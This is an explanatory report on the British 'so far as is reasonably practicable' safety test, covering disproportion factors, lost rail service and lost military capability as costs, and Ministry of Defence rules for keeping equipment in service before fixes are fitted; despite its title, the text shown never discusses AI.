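# Lost capability and lost service as a cost of safety: British defence and rail practice, and what it implies for AI

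## How the reasonable practicability test works

British health and safety law requires organisations to reduce risks to people "so far as is reasonably practicable". This means the duty holder, the organisation or person responsible for controlling a risk, must adopt a safety measure unless the sacrifice it requires is grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds. The sacrifice is usually money, but sometimes it is lost function, such as equipment that does less or trains that run slower. A safeguard that makes an AI system less capable or less available involves the same kind of sacrifice.

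Suppose a lower speed limit on a stretch of railway would prevent some accidents but delay every train that passes. The prevented accidents clearly count as a safety benefit, but the delay is harder to classify. It could be a burden of imposing the limit, like the expense of the signs. It could be a loss of the benefit that justifies the railway's dangers, since people accept some risk in order to travel fast. Or it could be a safety risk, if passengers tire of slow trains and drive instead. How the delay is classified can decide whether the law requires the limit.

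### The duty and who has to prove what

The main duties come from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Section 2 requires employers to protect their employees, and section 3 requires them to protect anyone else their work puts at risk, which on a railway includes passengers. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the rail regulator, summarises both duties for its inspectors in *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2022). SFAIRP stands for the statutory phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers more often write ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", and regulators apply the same test under either name.

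Under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, a defendant in a prosecution has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The law firm CMS notes in *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden of proof* that the Court of Appeal's 2002 decision in Davies v Health and Safety Executive appears to have settled conflicting rulings on this burden of proof.

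The test is older than the Act. In Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine owner could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. As CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) records, the Coal Mines Act 1911 made the owner liable unless he could prove that preventing the breach was not reasonably practicable. In Lord Justice Asquith's account, the owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice, "whether in money, time or trouble", and escapes liability only by showing "a gross disproportion between them". Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

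Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reads Edwards as a presumption in favour of the measure. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis (CBA) supports a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs, but on HSE's reading the measure goes ahead unless its costs grossly exceed its benefits. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples: spending £1 million to save five staff from bruised knees is obviously too much, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate.

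### The test as a formula

When a duty holder does put numbers on the comparison, it may refuse a measure only if

C / B > D

C is the sacrifice in pounds. B is the safety benefit, which for fatal accidents is the expected number of deaths prevented multiplied by the value of preventing a fatality (VPF). D is the disproportion factor, a number above 1 that no statute or court has fixed.

The value of preventing a fatality (VPF) is a price for small reductions in risk across many people, not the worth of a particular life or the compensation due for its loss. HSE derived its figure from the one the transport department used to appraise new roads, and put it at about £1 million in 2001 and £1,336,800 in 2003. HSE raises its figure as national income per head grows, the rail industry recalculates its own every year, and pipeline operators revised theirs in January 2026 in UKOPA's *Application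 of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026). Anyone making a decision therefore needs the current year's figure for their sector.

On D there are only rules of thumb. HSE, in its principles for CBA, has no algorithm for it and traces the usual numbers to its own submission to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The engineering consultancy Arup collected the factors used in several sectors for ORR and Network Rail, which owns the main-line track. Arup's *Costs and Benefits of Safety Interventions* (2025) gives these values:

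| Sector or body | Disproportion factor |
|---|---|
| HSE, general | 2 to 10 |
| UK non-mainline railway | 3 |
| UK high-speed railway | 3 |
| Canadian main-line railway | 3 to 8 |
| Australian rail safety regulator | 2 to 10, following HSE |
| UK nuclear regulator | 10 for high risks |
| UK major-hazard and offshore sites (HSE) | 1 to 10 |
| A UK energy operator | 1 to 100, rising with individual risk |

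The factors vary widely, and some have little support. HSE has since withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, the source for the major-hazard row. Arup found that Network Rail had no clear view of which factors were appropriate, except for level crossings, though Network Rail had commissioned work to settle the question.

A worked example from HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* shows how much D can raise the amount a company may have to spend. A chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people, and it will run for 25 years. The expected number of deaths is 20 × 0.00001 × 25, or 0.005. At the 2003 VPF, preventing them is worth £6,684. Preventing injuries as well brings the total benefit to £9,283. HSE considers a D above 10 unlikely here, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

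Now suppose a device costing £60,000 would do it, so C / B is about 6.5. The company has to buy the device if D is 10, but the formula would let it refuse if D is 3.

Even that refusal would be weakly supported, because HSE warns that the inputs to such a calculation can be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Exceeding D by a smaller factor than that is not compelling evidence unless the analyst has already used the most cautious values, and 6.5 exceeds 3 by a factor of only about 2.2.

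There is also a dispute over whether D belongs in the law at all. The law firm Burges Salmon points to a passage in the later case of Baker v Quantum that calls the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. In 2025 a government-appointed taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended secondary legislation under the 1974 Act to replace the gross disproportion test with a test of what is proportionate. The government's response, *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), supports all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026). The change would matter a good deal for lost function, because with D at 3 a duty holder may have to give up as much as £3 of output for £1 of safety, and a plain proportionality test would presumably lower that ceiling.

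### What the arithmetic cannot settle

The formula applies only within limits that HSE set out in 2001 in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which divides risks into three regions. In the unacceptable region, an activity has to stop or become safer whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. As a guideline, this region begins at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. In the broadly acceptable region, where the yearly risk is below about 1 in a million, HSE would not usually press for further measures, although the duty to take reasonably practicable ones remains. In the tolerable region between these two, people put up with risks for the sake of some benefit, on condition that the duty holder keeps them as low as reasonably practicable.

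Risks rarely reach the upper limits. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) and 1 in 21,438 in construction, both far below the limit for workers. HSE treats the boundaries as guidelines and notes that what is tolerable may differ between peace and war. HSE (2025) is reviewing its older guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles of this framework.

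Most decisions are made by following good practice, without a calculation. HSE uses the term for the standards of control that it has recognised as satisfying the law in a given kind of case. A duty holder who departs from them must show that the alternative is at least as effective, and cannot use a CBA to justify falling below the standard. Common practice is not automatically good practice, because a whole industry can fall short. A new technology may have no relevant standard. The duty holder then follows whatever good practice does apply, considers what more it could do, and compares the risk with the sacrifice from first principles.

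Even then, the comparison is often a matter of reasoned judgement. In *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) calls the test primarily qualitative and reduces it to two questions: what more could the duty holder do, and why shouldn't it? A CBA can support the answer, but in HSE's view it cannot make the case alone, override a statutory duty, or justify an intolerable risk or plainly poor engineering.

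HSE, ORR and ONR also disregard whether a particular duty holder can afford a measure. HSE's reason is fairness between firms, since otherwise a struggling company could lawfully run greater risks than a prosperous competitor. The test compares the size of the sacrifice with the safety gained, so a duty holder can argue that a measure costs too much for what it prevents, but not that the cost would bankrupt it.

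### Three places for lost function

The most direct place for lost function is in C, as a sacrifice. HSE, in its guidelines on judging ALARP, accepts productivity losses that result directly from a measure, and gives the example of a new guard that makes a machine less efficient. ORR accepts them too. So the delay from a speed limit can count, but HSE attaches conditions that shrink many such claims:

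- The loss has to be the duty holder's own. On HSE's checklist a train operator could count lost fares and extra crew hours, but not the passengers' wasted time. (When HSE itself appraises a possible regulation, it does recognise lost convenience and choice as costs. The rail industry has its own rules on cost.)
- The loss has to be real. Oil that stays in the field while engineers work on a platform is deferred production, so the operator can count little more than interest on the delay and some running costs.
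- If a temporary shutdown tips the balance, the duty holder has to show that doing the work during planned maintenance would not tip it back.

When a safety measure causes losses every year, later losses also count for less than earlier ones. On HSE's 2003 figures, analysts discount future costs at no less than 3.5% a year and future safety benefits at no more than 1.5%. At those rates, £1 of delay twenty years from now counts as about 50p today, while £1 of safety benefit counts as about 74p. A permanent speed limit therefore looks better when assessed over a long period than over its first year alone.

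Function can also be the benefit that justifies running the activity at all. HSE lists employment, cheaper production, personal convenience and essential supplies such as electricity among the benefits for which people tolerate risk. This kind of benefit helps decide whether a railway should run, but not which precautions it should take. The two questions are hard to separate when a business could not achieve its "very essence or ethos" without a particular design. HSE accepts that the business may then be unable to reject the design, and asks instead how to make it as safe as reasonably practicable. It expects such cases to be rare, because most businesses have several ways of doing what they exist to do. For example, a high-speed railway can lower the speed limit on one curve and still provide a high-speed service.

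Lastly, losing function can create new risk. If slower trains push passengers onto the roads, some of them will die in road accidents. This risk displacement is measured in lives. HSE's treatment of it depends on whether the hazard stays the same. Where a measure moves the same hazard onto other people, as when a fan blows fumes out of a workshop towards the neighbours, the added risk is subtracted from the benefit B. Where it creates a different hazard, the duty holder has to control the new risk separately, and should drop the measure if the new risk, properly controlled, is still greater than the old one. HSE also limits the duty to risks that the duty holder can control or mitigate, so it is doubtful how far a train operator is responsible for road accidents.

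Under the formula, a duty holder can refuse a measure only when its cost (C) is greater than its safety benefit (B) multiplied by the disproportion factor (D). Because D multiplies only the safety benefit, a pound of delay counts once if it is added to C, but D times if it is subtracted from B.

Suppose the speed limit costs £0.5 million to install and run, costs the operator £1.5 million in fares and crew time, and prevents accidents worth £2 million, with D at 3. The sacrifice is £2 million, so C / B is 1, which is below D, and the operator has to impose the limit. But the operator might argue that fast travel is itself a benefit of the railway and deduct the same £1.5 million from B. B then falls to £0.5 million, C / B rises to 4, and the limit appears to fail the test. The operator has counted the same delay twice, and with D at 3, the delay counts for four times as much as it should.

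Road deaths are a separate consequence from delay, so both can be counted, provided that the £1.5 million does not already include a price for the deaths. If the deaths were valued at £0.2 million, that would be far too little to rule out the limit. If they were valued at more than £2 million and the operator was responsible for them, HSE's rule on new hazards would rule out the limit regardless of the cost of delay.

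## How British defence guidance counts lost military capability

The Ministry of Defence has to apply the reasonable practicability test to equipment built for combat. Suppose an armoured vehicle tends to roll over on rough ground. Lowering its top speed would prevent some accidents, but the vehicle would take longer to reach cover under fire. The army would lose some military capability, meaning what armed forces can do with their equipment and people. The ministry has counted such losses as a cost of safety since at least 2007. It has changed the wording of the rule in that time, and two of its current documents give different versions.

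### Which definition is current

Defence Standard 00-56 contains the safety requirements that the Ministry of Defence puts into contracts with its suppliers. Issue 4, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), required contractors to reduce every safety risk until it was ALARP. The ministry's equipment organisation, Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), quoted Issue 4's definition of ALARP in its procedure SMP07, *Risk and ALARP Evaluation* (2007). Under that definition, a project team could stop reducing a risk once the cost of going further was grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and that cost "includes the loss of defence capability as well as financial or other resource costs". Lost military capability was therefore part of C, the sacrifice, in the formula C / B > D.

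DE&S was less consistent in 2013. In leaflet 02/2011, the Ministry of Defence's *ALARP in a Military Equipment Capability Context* (2013), one paragraph lists the sacrifice as "money, time, trouble and capability". Two others list only money, time and trouble, as in the Edwards case. A fourth includes the effects of withdrawing equipment from service under "time and trouble", which would make lost military capability part of the traditional list rather than an addition to it. The differences probably had little effect on decisions, since even a team working from the shortest list could argue that losing the use of a weapon counts as trouble.

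The version of SMP07 now in force, the Ministry of Defence's *Risk and ALARP Evaluation* (July 2021), replaces the earlier definition of ALARP, which was written for defence, with HSE's definition for workplaces in general. Reasonable practicability now means "weighing a risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it". Further down, DE&S still tells teams that cost covers more than finance, "including penalties to military capability". The same sentence appeared in the 2007 version, where it explained the definition at the top of the procedure. It is now the main authority in SMP07 for counting lost capability as a cost.

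The change is fairly recent. DE&S still presented the capability wording as SMP07's own definition in training slides from February 2019 (Ministry of Defence, *Journey to ALARP*, 2019).

The ministry's regulator for ordnance, munitions and explosives still uses an older definition, in which cost includes "the loss of defence capability". Its code of practice DCOP 105, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Management* (2026), attributes this definition to Def Stan 00-056 (as the ministry now writes the number). SMP07 is also current, but it attributes a different definition to the same standard.

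SMP07 quotes the current definition. The standard's current edition is Issue 8, dated 14 October 2023. Its Part 1, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), contains the "trouble, time and money" definition word for word, and that definition does not mention capability. An earlier issue must already have had the new text, because SMP07 quoted it two years before Issue 8. The regulator created DCOP 105 in December 2023, two months after Issue 8, and the code's latest revision, from February 2026, still has the old wording. The code's quotation also differs from the 2007 text by adding "time" to the list of costs. Its definition of risk management does not match Issue 8 either, which suggests that its writers worked from an older issue or from another document that quoted one.

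The Ministry of Defence itself still weighs military capability, whatever definition the contract uses. The standard sets requirements for contractors, but they do not make the final judgement. Under Issue 8, only an "accountable person", someone with authority to make executive decisions about safety, can judge whether a risk is ALARP. The ministry asks contractors to point out new technology that might make a discarded design practicable, so that the ministry can decide which improvements to adopt while still meeting its operational commitments.

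Contractors have a weaker case for counting lost capability as a cost of safety. They have their own duties under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 and cannot claim the Crown's immunity from prosecution. In Part 2 of *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), which gives guidance on meeting the requirements, the Ministry of Defence accepts that a contractor's legal duties may conflict with the operational imperative, a defined military need. It leaves the two sides to deal with any conflict in the contract. HSE's rule that a sacrifice must be the duty holder's own also weakens the contractor's case, because the armed forces, rather than the contractor, lose the capability.

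None of these definitions is law. The statute uses the words "reasonably practicable", and as the Ministry of Defence noted in 2013, the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors count towards gross disproportion. The misquotation matters mainly to someone writing a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe. A munitions team that relied on DCOP 105's definition would be using text that the standard no longer contains. It would do better to cite SMP07's sentence about penalties to military capability. It could also cite a different paragraph of DCOP 105, where the Ministry of Defence lists "overall capability" among the factors that may affect an ALARP decision, along with damage to assets, reputation, and whether people knowingly take on the risk as part of their duty.

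### From good practice to a decision

A project team following SMP07 begins with the hazards that military equipment shares with ordinary workplaces, such as electrocution, lifting and working at height, and applies recognised good practice to them. For most military systems that will not be enough, especially for hazards that come from how the equipment functions, such as a gun turret that can turn while someone is standing in its path. For these hazards the team has to analyse the design.

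The analysis starts with a risk assessment. The team then lists its options, which the Ministry of Defence calls the fundamental stage. The ministry's suggestions include eliminating the hazard, making parts more reliable, adding protective equipment, and improving alarms, operating procedures or the emergency response. Those suggestions do not include reducing what the equipment can do, but the ministry says elsewhere that if a risk remains intolerable after every practicable measure, the team may have to redesign part of the system or change the military capability it asked for. The ministry went further in the 2019 slides and suggested that teams consider restricting capability even for a tolerable risk, once they have no other measures left to try.

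Next the team compares the options. Engineering judgement may be enough for a simple practical problem. For harder problems, the Ministry of Defence offers two methods, CBA and "decision analysis", which is a weighted scoring of the options. It says a team can use CBA where "the only relevant factors are cost and risk". A measure that slows a vehicle adds a third factor, so by that rule the team has to use decision analysis.

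SMP07 is not entirely consistent on this. A few paragraphs earlier, DE&S asks for a CBA of possible changes to most military systems and mentions "delay or reduction in capability" among the things to balance. But SMP07 doesn't explain how to include a reduction in military capability in a CBA, and scoring is the only method it describes that can account for one.

When a team can use cost-benefit analysis, it needs a value for preventing a fatality (VPF). The Ministry of Defence suggests using about £1,000,000 with a pessimistic estimate of the number of deaths. It adds that "no authoritative guidance is available", but the same procedure notes that the Department for Transport publishes VPF figures every year. The Health and Safety Executive was using about £1 million in 2001, and Defence Equipment & Support itself used £2 million in its 2019 slides.

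The choice between those two figures can decide whether a team must buy a safety modification. In the Ministry of Defence's worked example in the slides, an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would kill two people, and the equipment has 20 years of service left. The expected number of deaths is 0.04, so at £2 million each, preventing them is worth £80,000. DE&S then multiplies this by a disproportion factor that rises from 1 for the lowest class of risk to 10 for the highest. If the factor is 6, the team should be prepared to spend up to £480,000. With SMP07's VPF of £1 million, the limit falls to £240,000. The team would therefore have to buy a £300,000 modification if it valued each death prevented at £2 million, but could refuse it at £1 million.

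After the comparison, the team writes a safety justification that explains how it got from the original list of options to its choice. Finally, it puts the chosen option into practice and passes on any lessons for later projects.

### Weighted scoring and the missing test

The team gives each factor a weight for its importance. It then scores every option on every factor, multiplies each score by that factor's weight, and adds up the results for each option. According to the Ministry of Defence, "the option having the highest score will be the preferred solution".

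The armoured vehicle example now has two options, with invented scores out of 10. Option A is a heavy protection kit that makes a roll-over much less likely to kill the crew but slows the vehicle down. Option B is extra driver training and an alarm that sounds on steep slopes. A high score for cost means the option is cheap.

| | Risk reduction | Military capability kept | Cost | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
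|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A: protection kit | 9 | 4 | 5 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| Option B: training and alarm | 3 | 9 | 9 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Option A scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.7 with the first set of weights and ranks above option B, but the order reverses with the second set. The only difference is that the team has moved a tenth of the total weight from risk reduction to military capability. If the weight on cost stays at 0.2, the two options tie when the weight on risk reduction is about 0.44. SMP07 contains no advice on what the weights should be, and a reasonable officer could defend either set.

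A bigger problem is that the scoring doesn't test for gross disproportion. Under the second set of weights, choosing A over B gains 6 points of risk reduction, worth 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. It gives up 5 points of military capability and 4 points of cost, worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.8. The sacrifice is only about 1.2 times the benefit, yet the scoring rejects option A.

In effect, the team has used a disproportion factor of 1. With a factor of 3, it could reject option A only if the sacrifice were worth more than 7.2. To justify rejecting A at that factor by changing the weights, while keeping the weight on cost at 0.2, the team would have to cut the weight on risk reduction to below about 0.21.

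This comparison is rough, because the usual disproportion factors apply to sums of money, not points. The weights can already favour safety, but DE&S does not ask teams to build gross disproportion into them, and if a team did, readers could not tell from the scores how much it had allowed.

Scoring also compares the options as if only one could be chosen, whereas the law requires every measure that is reasonably practicable. If the army can reasonably both fit the protection kit and train the drivers, it must do both.

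A team could sensibly use the method by ranking the options by score and then asking, for each option it wants to reject, whether the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the safety the option would add. That would fit the rest of SMP07, where the Ministry of Defence keeps gross disproportion as the point at which risk reduction may stop. But a team that followed only the paragraph on scoring would never ask that question.

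### Whether the loss should count at all

The main argument for counting lost military capability is that the equipment exists to provide it. HSE lets a civilian firm count lost productivity, and military capability is the closest thing the armed forces have to a product. Counting only money as a sacrifice would also lead to absurd results. The army could prevent nearly all roll-overs by limiting its vehicles to walking pace, and because this would cost very little money, the law would then probably require it.

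Lost military capability can also put people in danger. For example, the Ministry of Defence says that withdrawing equipment that provides an essential layer of defence might create more risk than it removes.

That example shows how easily a team could count the same loss more than once. Leaflet 02/2011 treats military capability as part of the sacrifice, and its absence as a source of new risk. It also treats capability as the benefit that justifies the activity, because DE&S wants the burden of risk reduction weighed against "the benefits and necessity" of what the forces are doing. Each of these is reasonable by itself, but a team that counted the vehicle's lost speed as both a sacrifice and a lost benefit would repeat the train operator's mistake with delay. A team could also double count under SMP07, where the Ministry of Defence asks it to consider both the benefits of accepting a risk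 and the cost of reducing it further.

The serious objection is that a loss with no monetary value could be used to excuse any risk. An inspector can check a factory's claim that a new safety guard will reduce output against production records and sales, but a commander's claim that a slower vehicle could lose a battle concerns a war that may never happen. The ministry also has an interest in the answer because it wants to use the equipment, and it both chooses the weights and judges the result. The guidance contains three replies to this objection, some stronger than others.

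Teams have to record their reasons. Under SMP07 they must report the information they used, their approach, the people they consulted, and the justification for each conclusion. If there were several real alternatives, the Ministry of Defence wants enough detail to support the one they chose. Another of the Ministry's DE&S leaflets, *System Safety Risk Management* (2019), also calls for "robust and auditable" arguments. The Ministry's training slides say that explaining what a team did not do, and why, is as important as stating what it decided to do.

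A good record would show an inspector that the choice of option B for the armoured vehicle depended on giving risk reduction a weight of 0.4 and not 0.44, and the inspector could ask why. The team could find this out for itself by varying the weights, just as the Ministry of Defence tells duty holders to vary the assumptions in a CBA. But the inspector would still have no standard for saying that 0.4 was wrong. In SMP07 the Ministry of Defence warns teams not to respond to a failed tolerability criterion by changing the criterion, but it gives no similar warning about weights.

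The second reply, that teams must search for other measures, is stronger. SMP07 and DCOP 105 require teams to show that they have looked actively and systematically for further ways to reduce the risk. If a project has not done this, the Ministry of Defence allows it to claim ALARP only on the grounds that it complies with good practice, and warns that this may be a weak justification. The search matters because a safety measure that greatly reduces military capability may have an alternative that reduces it much less.

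Suppose the team looks harder and finds a lighter protection kit that scores 7 for risk reduction, 8 for military capability kept and 5 for cost. It totals 6.9 with the first set of weights and 7.0 with the second, so it beats both original options either way. The heavy kit is still safer, though, and the weights still affect how the two kits compare. Choosing the heavy kit over the light one would involve an extra sacrifice of 1.2 times the extra benefit with the first set of weights, and twice the extra benefit with the second. If the disproportion factor is 3, both ratios are below it, and the army would still have to fit the heavy kit.

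The third reply concerns money. The Ministry of Defence says that affordability is not a legitimate factor, so a team cannot refuse the protection kit simply because its budget has run out. HSE takes the same position for civilian firms.

The guidance does not directly address whether a team can count the ammunition it could have bought with the money spent on the kit as military capability lost elsewhere. HSE's condition for lost productivity would exclude the ammunition, because HSE counts only losses that result directly from the measure, such as the vehicle's lost speed. If the ministry did allow the ammunition to be counted, every shortage of money would become a loss of military capability. The team would also be counting the same money twice, once as the price of the kit and once as the ammunition it might have bought.

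These replies make it harder to invent or exaggerate a loss, but they don't limit how much weight a real loss can have. Putting a price on the loss would, and the ministry could probably do that in some cases. If ten slow vehicles can do the work of eight fast ones, the lost speed costs the ministry no more than two extra vehicles with their crews, fuel and maintenance. The team can include that sum in a CBA as part of the sacrifice and apply a disproportion factor as usual. It should also deduct the risk to the extra crews from the safety benefit.

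Another advantage of this approach is that the ministry clearly bears the cost of the extra vehicles. If the ministry claimed instead that the public would be less well defended, the loss would look more like rail passengers' wasted time, which HSE's checklist does not allow a train operator to count. But replacement cost is only useful when a replacement can be bought in time. For a unique radar, or a vehicle the army needs next week, the team would still have to rely on scores and weights.

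## Keeping military equipment in use before the risk is fixed

Suppose the army finds that an armoured vehicle needs wider axles to stop it rolling over. The modification is reasonably practicable, so the army has to make it, but engineers will need two years to design, test and fit the new axles. Soldiers on operations depend on the vehicle. The army can't use the loss of military capability as a reason to refuse the axles, but it may be able to keep the vehicle in service until they are ready, under certain conditions.

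### Why the law might allow it

Under the Ministry of Defence's leaflet 02/2011, nobody may operate equipment, whether in trials, combat or disposal, until the ministry has formally assessed and justified its risks and declared them tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). But where there is an operational imperative, a team may make the declaration before it has fitted every safety measure, so that the armed forces keep an essential capability. The ministry says that money alone could not justify this.

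The argument depends on what the army can do now. When it discovers the problem, the new axles don't exist yet, so it can remove the risk immediately only by withdrawing the vehicle. The team therefore has to compare the deaths that withdrawal would prevent over the next two years with the military capability the army would lose in that time. If the loss is grossly disproportionate to the deaths prevented, the army can keep using the vehicle, but the case for fitting the new axles remains as strong as before.

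Withdrawing a vehicle can itself put soldiers in danger, for example if they have to patrol in one with thinner armour, so the duty holder has to decide which danger is greater. If the vehicle stays in service, the Ministry of Defence expects the team to go back to its risk assessment and look for anything that would reduce the risk immediately.

The leaflet dates from March 2013 and is still in force. *Safety and Environmental Protection Leaflets*, Defence Equipment and Support's index to the current leaflets, included it in May 2026. *ASEMS Supporting Documentation*, also from Defence Equipment and Support, lists three old versions of the companion leaflet on risk referral as superseded, but does not list this leaflet among them.

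However, the leaflet is only guidance. According to Defence Equipment and Support's *ASEMS Part 2*, the organisation has moved any policy in the leaflets into a separate policy document. Some of the leaflet's references are also out of date, including one to the 2007 issue of Defence Standard 00-56. A team can still use the leaflet to work out whether equipment may stay in service, but needs newer documents to find out who may approve the decision.

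### The conditions

Paragraph 22 of the leaflet contains the conditions that the Ministry of Defence attaches to early use:

- **A costed programme.** The team must have a fully costed programme for introducing the permanent fix as soon as reasonably practicable. If it misses the programme's dates, "in particular for financial reasons", the risk is no longer ALARP.
- **Interim controls.** The team must investigate every weaker measure that it could apply in the meantime, and adopt those that are practicable. For the armoured vehicle, these might include a speed limit and a ban on steep slopes.
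- **A closely defined need.** The team has to define the operational imperative and state what it excludes. The army might allow patrols in a war zone, for example, but no training exercises at home.
- **Revalidation.** If the operational imperative changes, the team has to justify the ALARP status again.
- **Endorsement.** If the remaining risk is still unacceptable, someone sufficiently senior has to endorse the decision to tolerate it.
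- **Continual review.** The team must keep checking that the interim controls work, and carry out further risk analysis if circumstances change or anyone doubts them.
- **Records.** The team must enter all the options in the hazard log, the safety case and the safety management plan.

The programme's dates matter because they affect which interim controls the law requires. In DE&S's earlier example, the spending limit of £480,000 over 20 years equals £24,000 for each year the team eliminates the risk.

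Suppose a temporary roll cage costing £100,000 would eliminate the risk until the new axles arrive. If the wait is two years, the limit is £48,000 and the team can refuse the cage. If the wait is five years, the limit is £120,000 and the team has to fit it. A team that promises the axles in two years and takes five has therefore left out a measure it would have had to take under an accurate timetable. This is a good reason to cancel the ALARP status when a programme slips, whatever caused the delay.

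### The two-option example as a timeline

The Ministry of Defence leaflet gives the example of a military system with an unacceptable risk, without naming the system or giving any dates. Eliminating the hazard isn't feasible because the forces need to keep the system in service, but the team has found two reasonably practicable options. Option 1 is an engineering modification that will take considerable time, and Option 2 is an interim control that is quick to introduce but gives less protection.

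| Stage | What the team does | Level of risk | Can the forces use the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Assesses the risk and identifies both options | Unacceptable | No, unless exceptional circumstances apply |
| Interim control introduced | Declares the risk ALARP, with a funded and approved plan for the modification and the operating duty holder's agreement to manage the risk | Tolerable | Yes, for the defined need |
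| Modification in progress | Designs and tests the modification while reviewing the interim control | Tolerable | Yes, as long as the conditions hold |
| Modification fitted | Updates the assessment and records | Broadly acceptable | Yes |

The team can declare the risk ALARP only when the interim control is in place. If the army discovers the roll-over problem on Monday and can't introduce a speed limit until Thursday, it should normally park the vehicles until then.

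The modification remains compulsory. The team may not abandon or delay it purely for financial reasons, even if the interim control works well and nobody has been hurt. The Ministry of Defence applies similar reasoning to safety measures that become available later. A new measure does not necessarily mean the existing risk has stopped being ALARP, but the team must introduce the measure as soon as reasonably practicable and may need to restrict the equipment until then.

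### Accepting a risk that is not ALARP

The example is fairly easy because the interim control makes the risk tolerable. Sometimes no available control does, or a team has a worthwhile measure but no money for it. If the forces still want to use the equipment, they would need a different kind of permission. Declaring a risk ALARP means claiming that the ministry has done everything reasonably practicable for the time being. The other kind of permission means admitting that it hasn't, or that the risk is still intolerable, and going ahead because of the military need.

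The leaflet makes an exception of this second kind for commanders, who in exceptional circumstances may operate "for very short periods outside the ALARP boundary" to meet an immediate operational imperative. For instance, a commander might order drivers to ignore the interim speed limit to escape an ambush. The Ministry of Defence does not say how long a "very short" period can be, or how senior the commander must be.

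A flowchart at the end of the leaflet shows where exceptional circumstances fit in. The team first asks whether the risk is ALARP and tolerable without restricting what the equipment can do. If it isn't, the team asks whether a restriction would make it so. If no restriction would, the operating duty holder considers whether exceptional circumstances apply. If they do, the activity may continue until those circumstances end, and the search for safety improvements begins. Otherwise the activity doesn't go ahead.

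The flowchart has two drafting problems. The Ministry of Defence defines exceptional circumstances as those in which failing to carry out an activity is more dangerous "than ceasing the activity", which compares stopping with stopping. The ministry presumably meant that stopping is more dangerous than carrying on. The flowchart also labels the risk ALARP and tolerable while the circumstances last, although the team has just answered twice that it is not. The leaflet's main text more accurately describes commanders as operating outside the ALARP boundary.

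For longer use, teams have a formal referral process, set out in Defence Equipment and Support's *Equipment Safety and Environmental Protection (SEP) Risk Referral* (2024). It is compulsory for Class A risks, the highest class, which DE&S considers intolerable unless there are exceptional reasons for the activity. The process uses a form with six parts:

1. The project team describes the hazard, the measures it has not taken and why, and the operational consequences of withdrawing the equipment. It includes the results of any CBA.
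2. A senior DE&S official can recommend withdrawal, seek funds, or refer the risk to the operator. A referral comes with a declaration that DE&S is "unable to declare" the risk ALARP and tolerable.
3. Duty holders in the armed forces, at three successive levels, can stop the activity, change how they use the equipment to reduce the risk, or decide that there is an operational justification for accepting it. These levels take up parts 3 to 5. A risk reaches the next level only if a duty holder refers it upwards.
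4. In part 6, a minister notes the decision or disagrees with it.

The declaration in part 2 gives two possible reasons for not reducing the risk further: a lack of funds or resources, and an operationally unacceptable delay. Citing a lack of funds or resources is consistent with the rule that money alone cannot justify early use, because it only explains why DE&S cannot call the risk ALARP and why somebody more senior has to decide what happens next.

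A footnote to the declaration adds that the solution is "demonstrated to pass the grossly disproportionate assessment". The wording is ambiguous, but Defence Equipment and Support probably means that the solution would be worth its cost. In that case, a completed form could show that the ministry knew of a reasonably practicable measure and didn't take it. A minister's signature would give permission within the ministry but would not change the duty in the 1974 Act.

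### Who can give permission

Military aviation divides authority most clearly. The Ministry of Defence's *Ownership and Management of Operating Risk (Risk to Life)* (Regulatory Article 1210, Issue 9) gives aviation duty holders a personal duty of care to the people their flying affects. Duty holders have three levels. A delivery duty holder supervises an activity from day to day, an operating duty holder provides senior management oversight, and a senior duty holder is usually the head of a military command, such as the Royal Air Force.

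The duty holder's level depends on how severe the worst credible accident would be and how often it might happen. "Catastrophic" means at least three deaths among ministry personnel involved in the activity, or one death of a member of the public. The following table combines the article's risk matrix with its rules on ownership:

| Likelihood | Minor injury | Major injury | One or two deaths among personnel | Catastrophic |
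|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several times a year | Operating | Operating | Senior | Senior |
| Once or more a year | Delivery | Operating | Operating | Senior |
| Once or more in ten years | Delivery | Delivery | Operating | Operating |
| Unlikely in ten years | Delivery | Delivery | Delivery | Operating |

A delivery duty holder therefore never owns a catastrophic risk, however unlikely the accident. The Ministry of Defence warns that a risk's position in the matrix shows only who should own it, not whether it is ALARP or tolerable.

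If an accident could damage public confidence in the institutions responsible for safety, a senior duty holder must own the risk and inform the Secretary of State for Defence before accepting it. The head of the Defence Safety Authority, the ministry's internal regulator and accident investigator, must also be told whenever a risk is referred to a senior duty holder or the Secretary of State.

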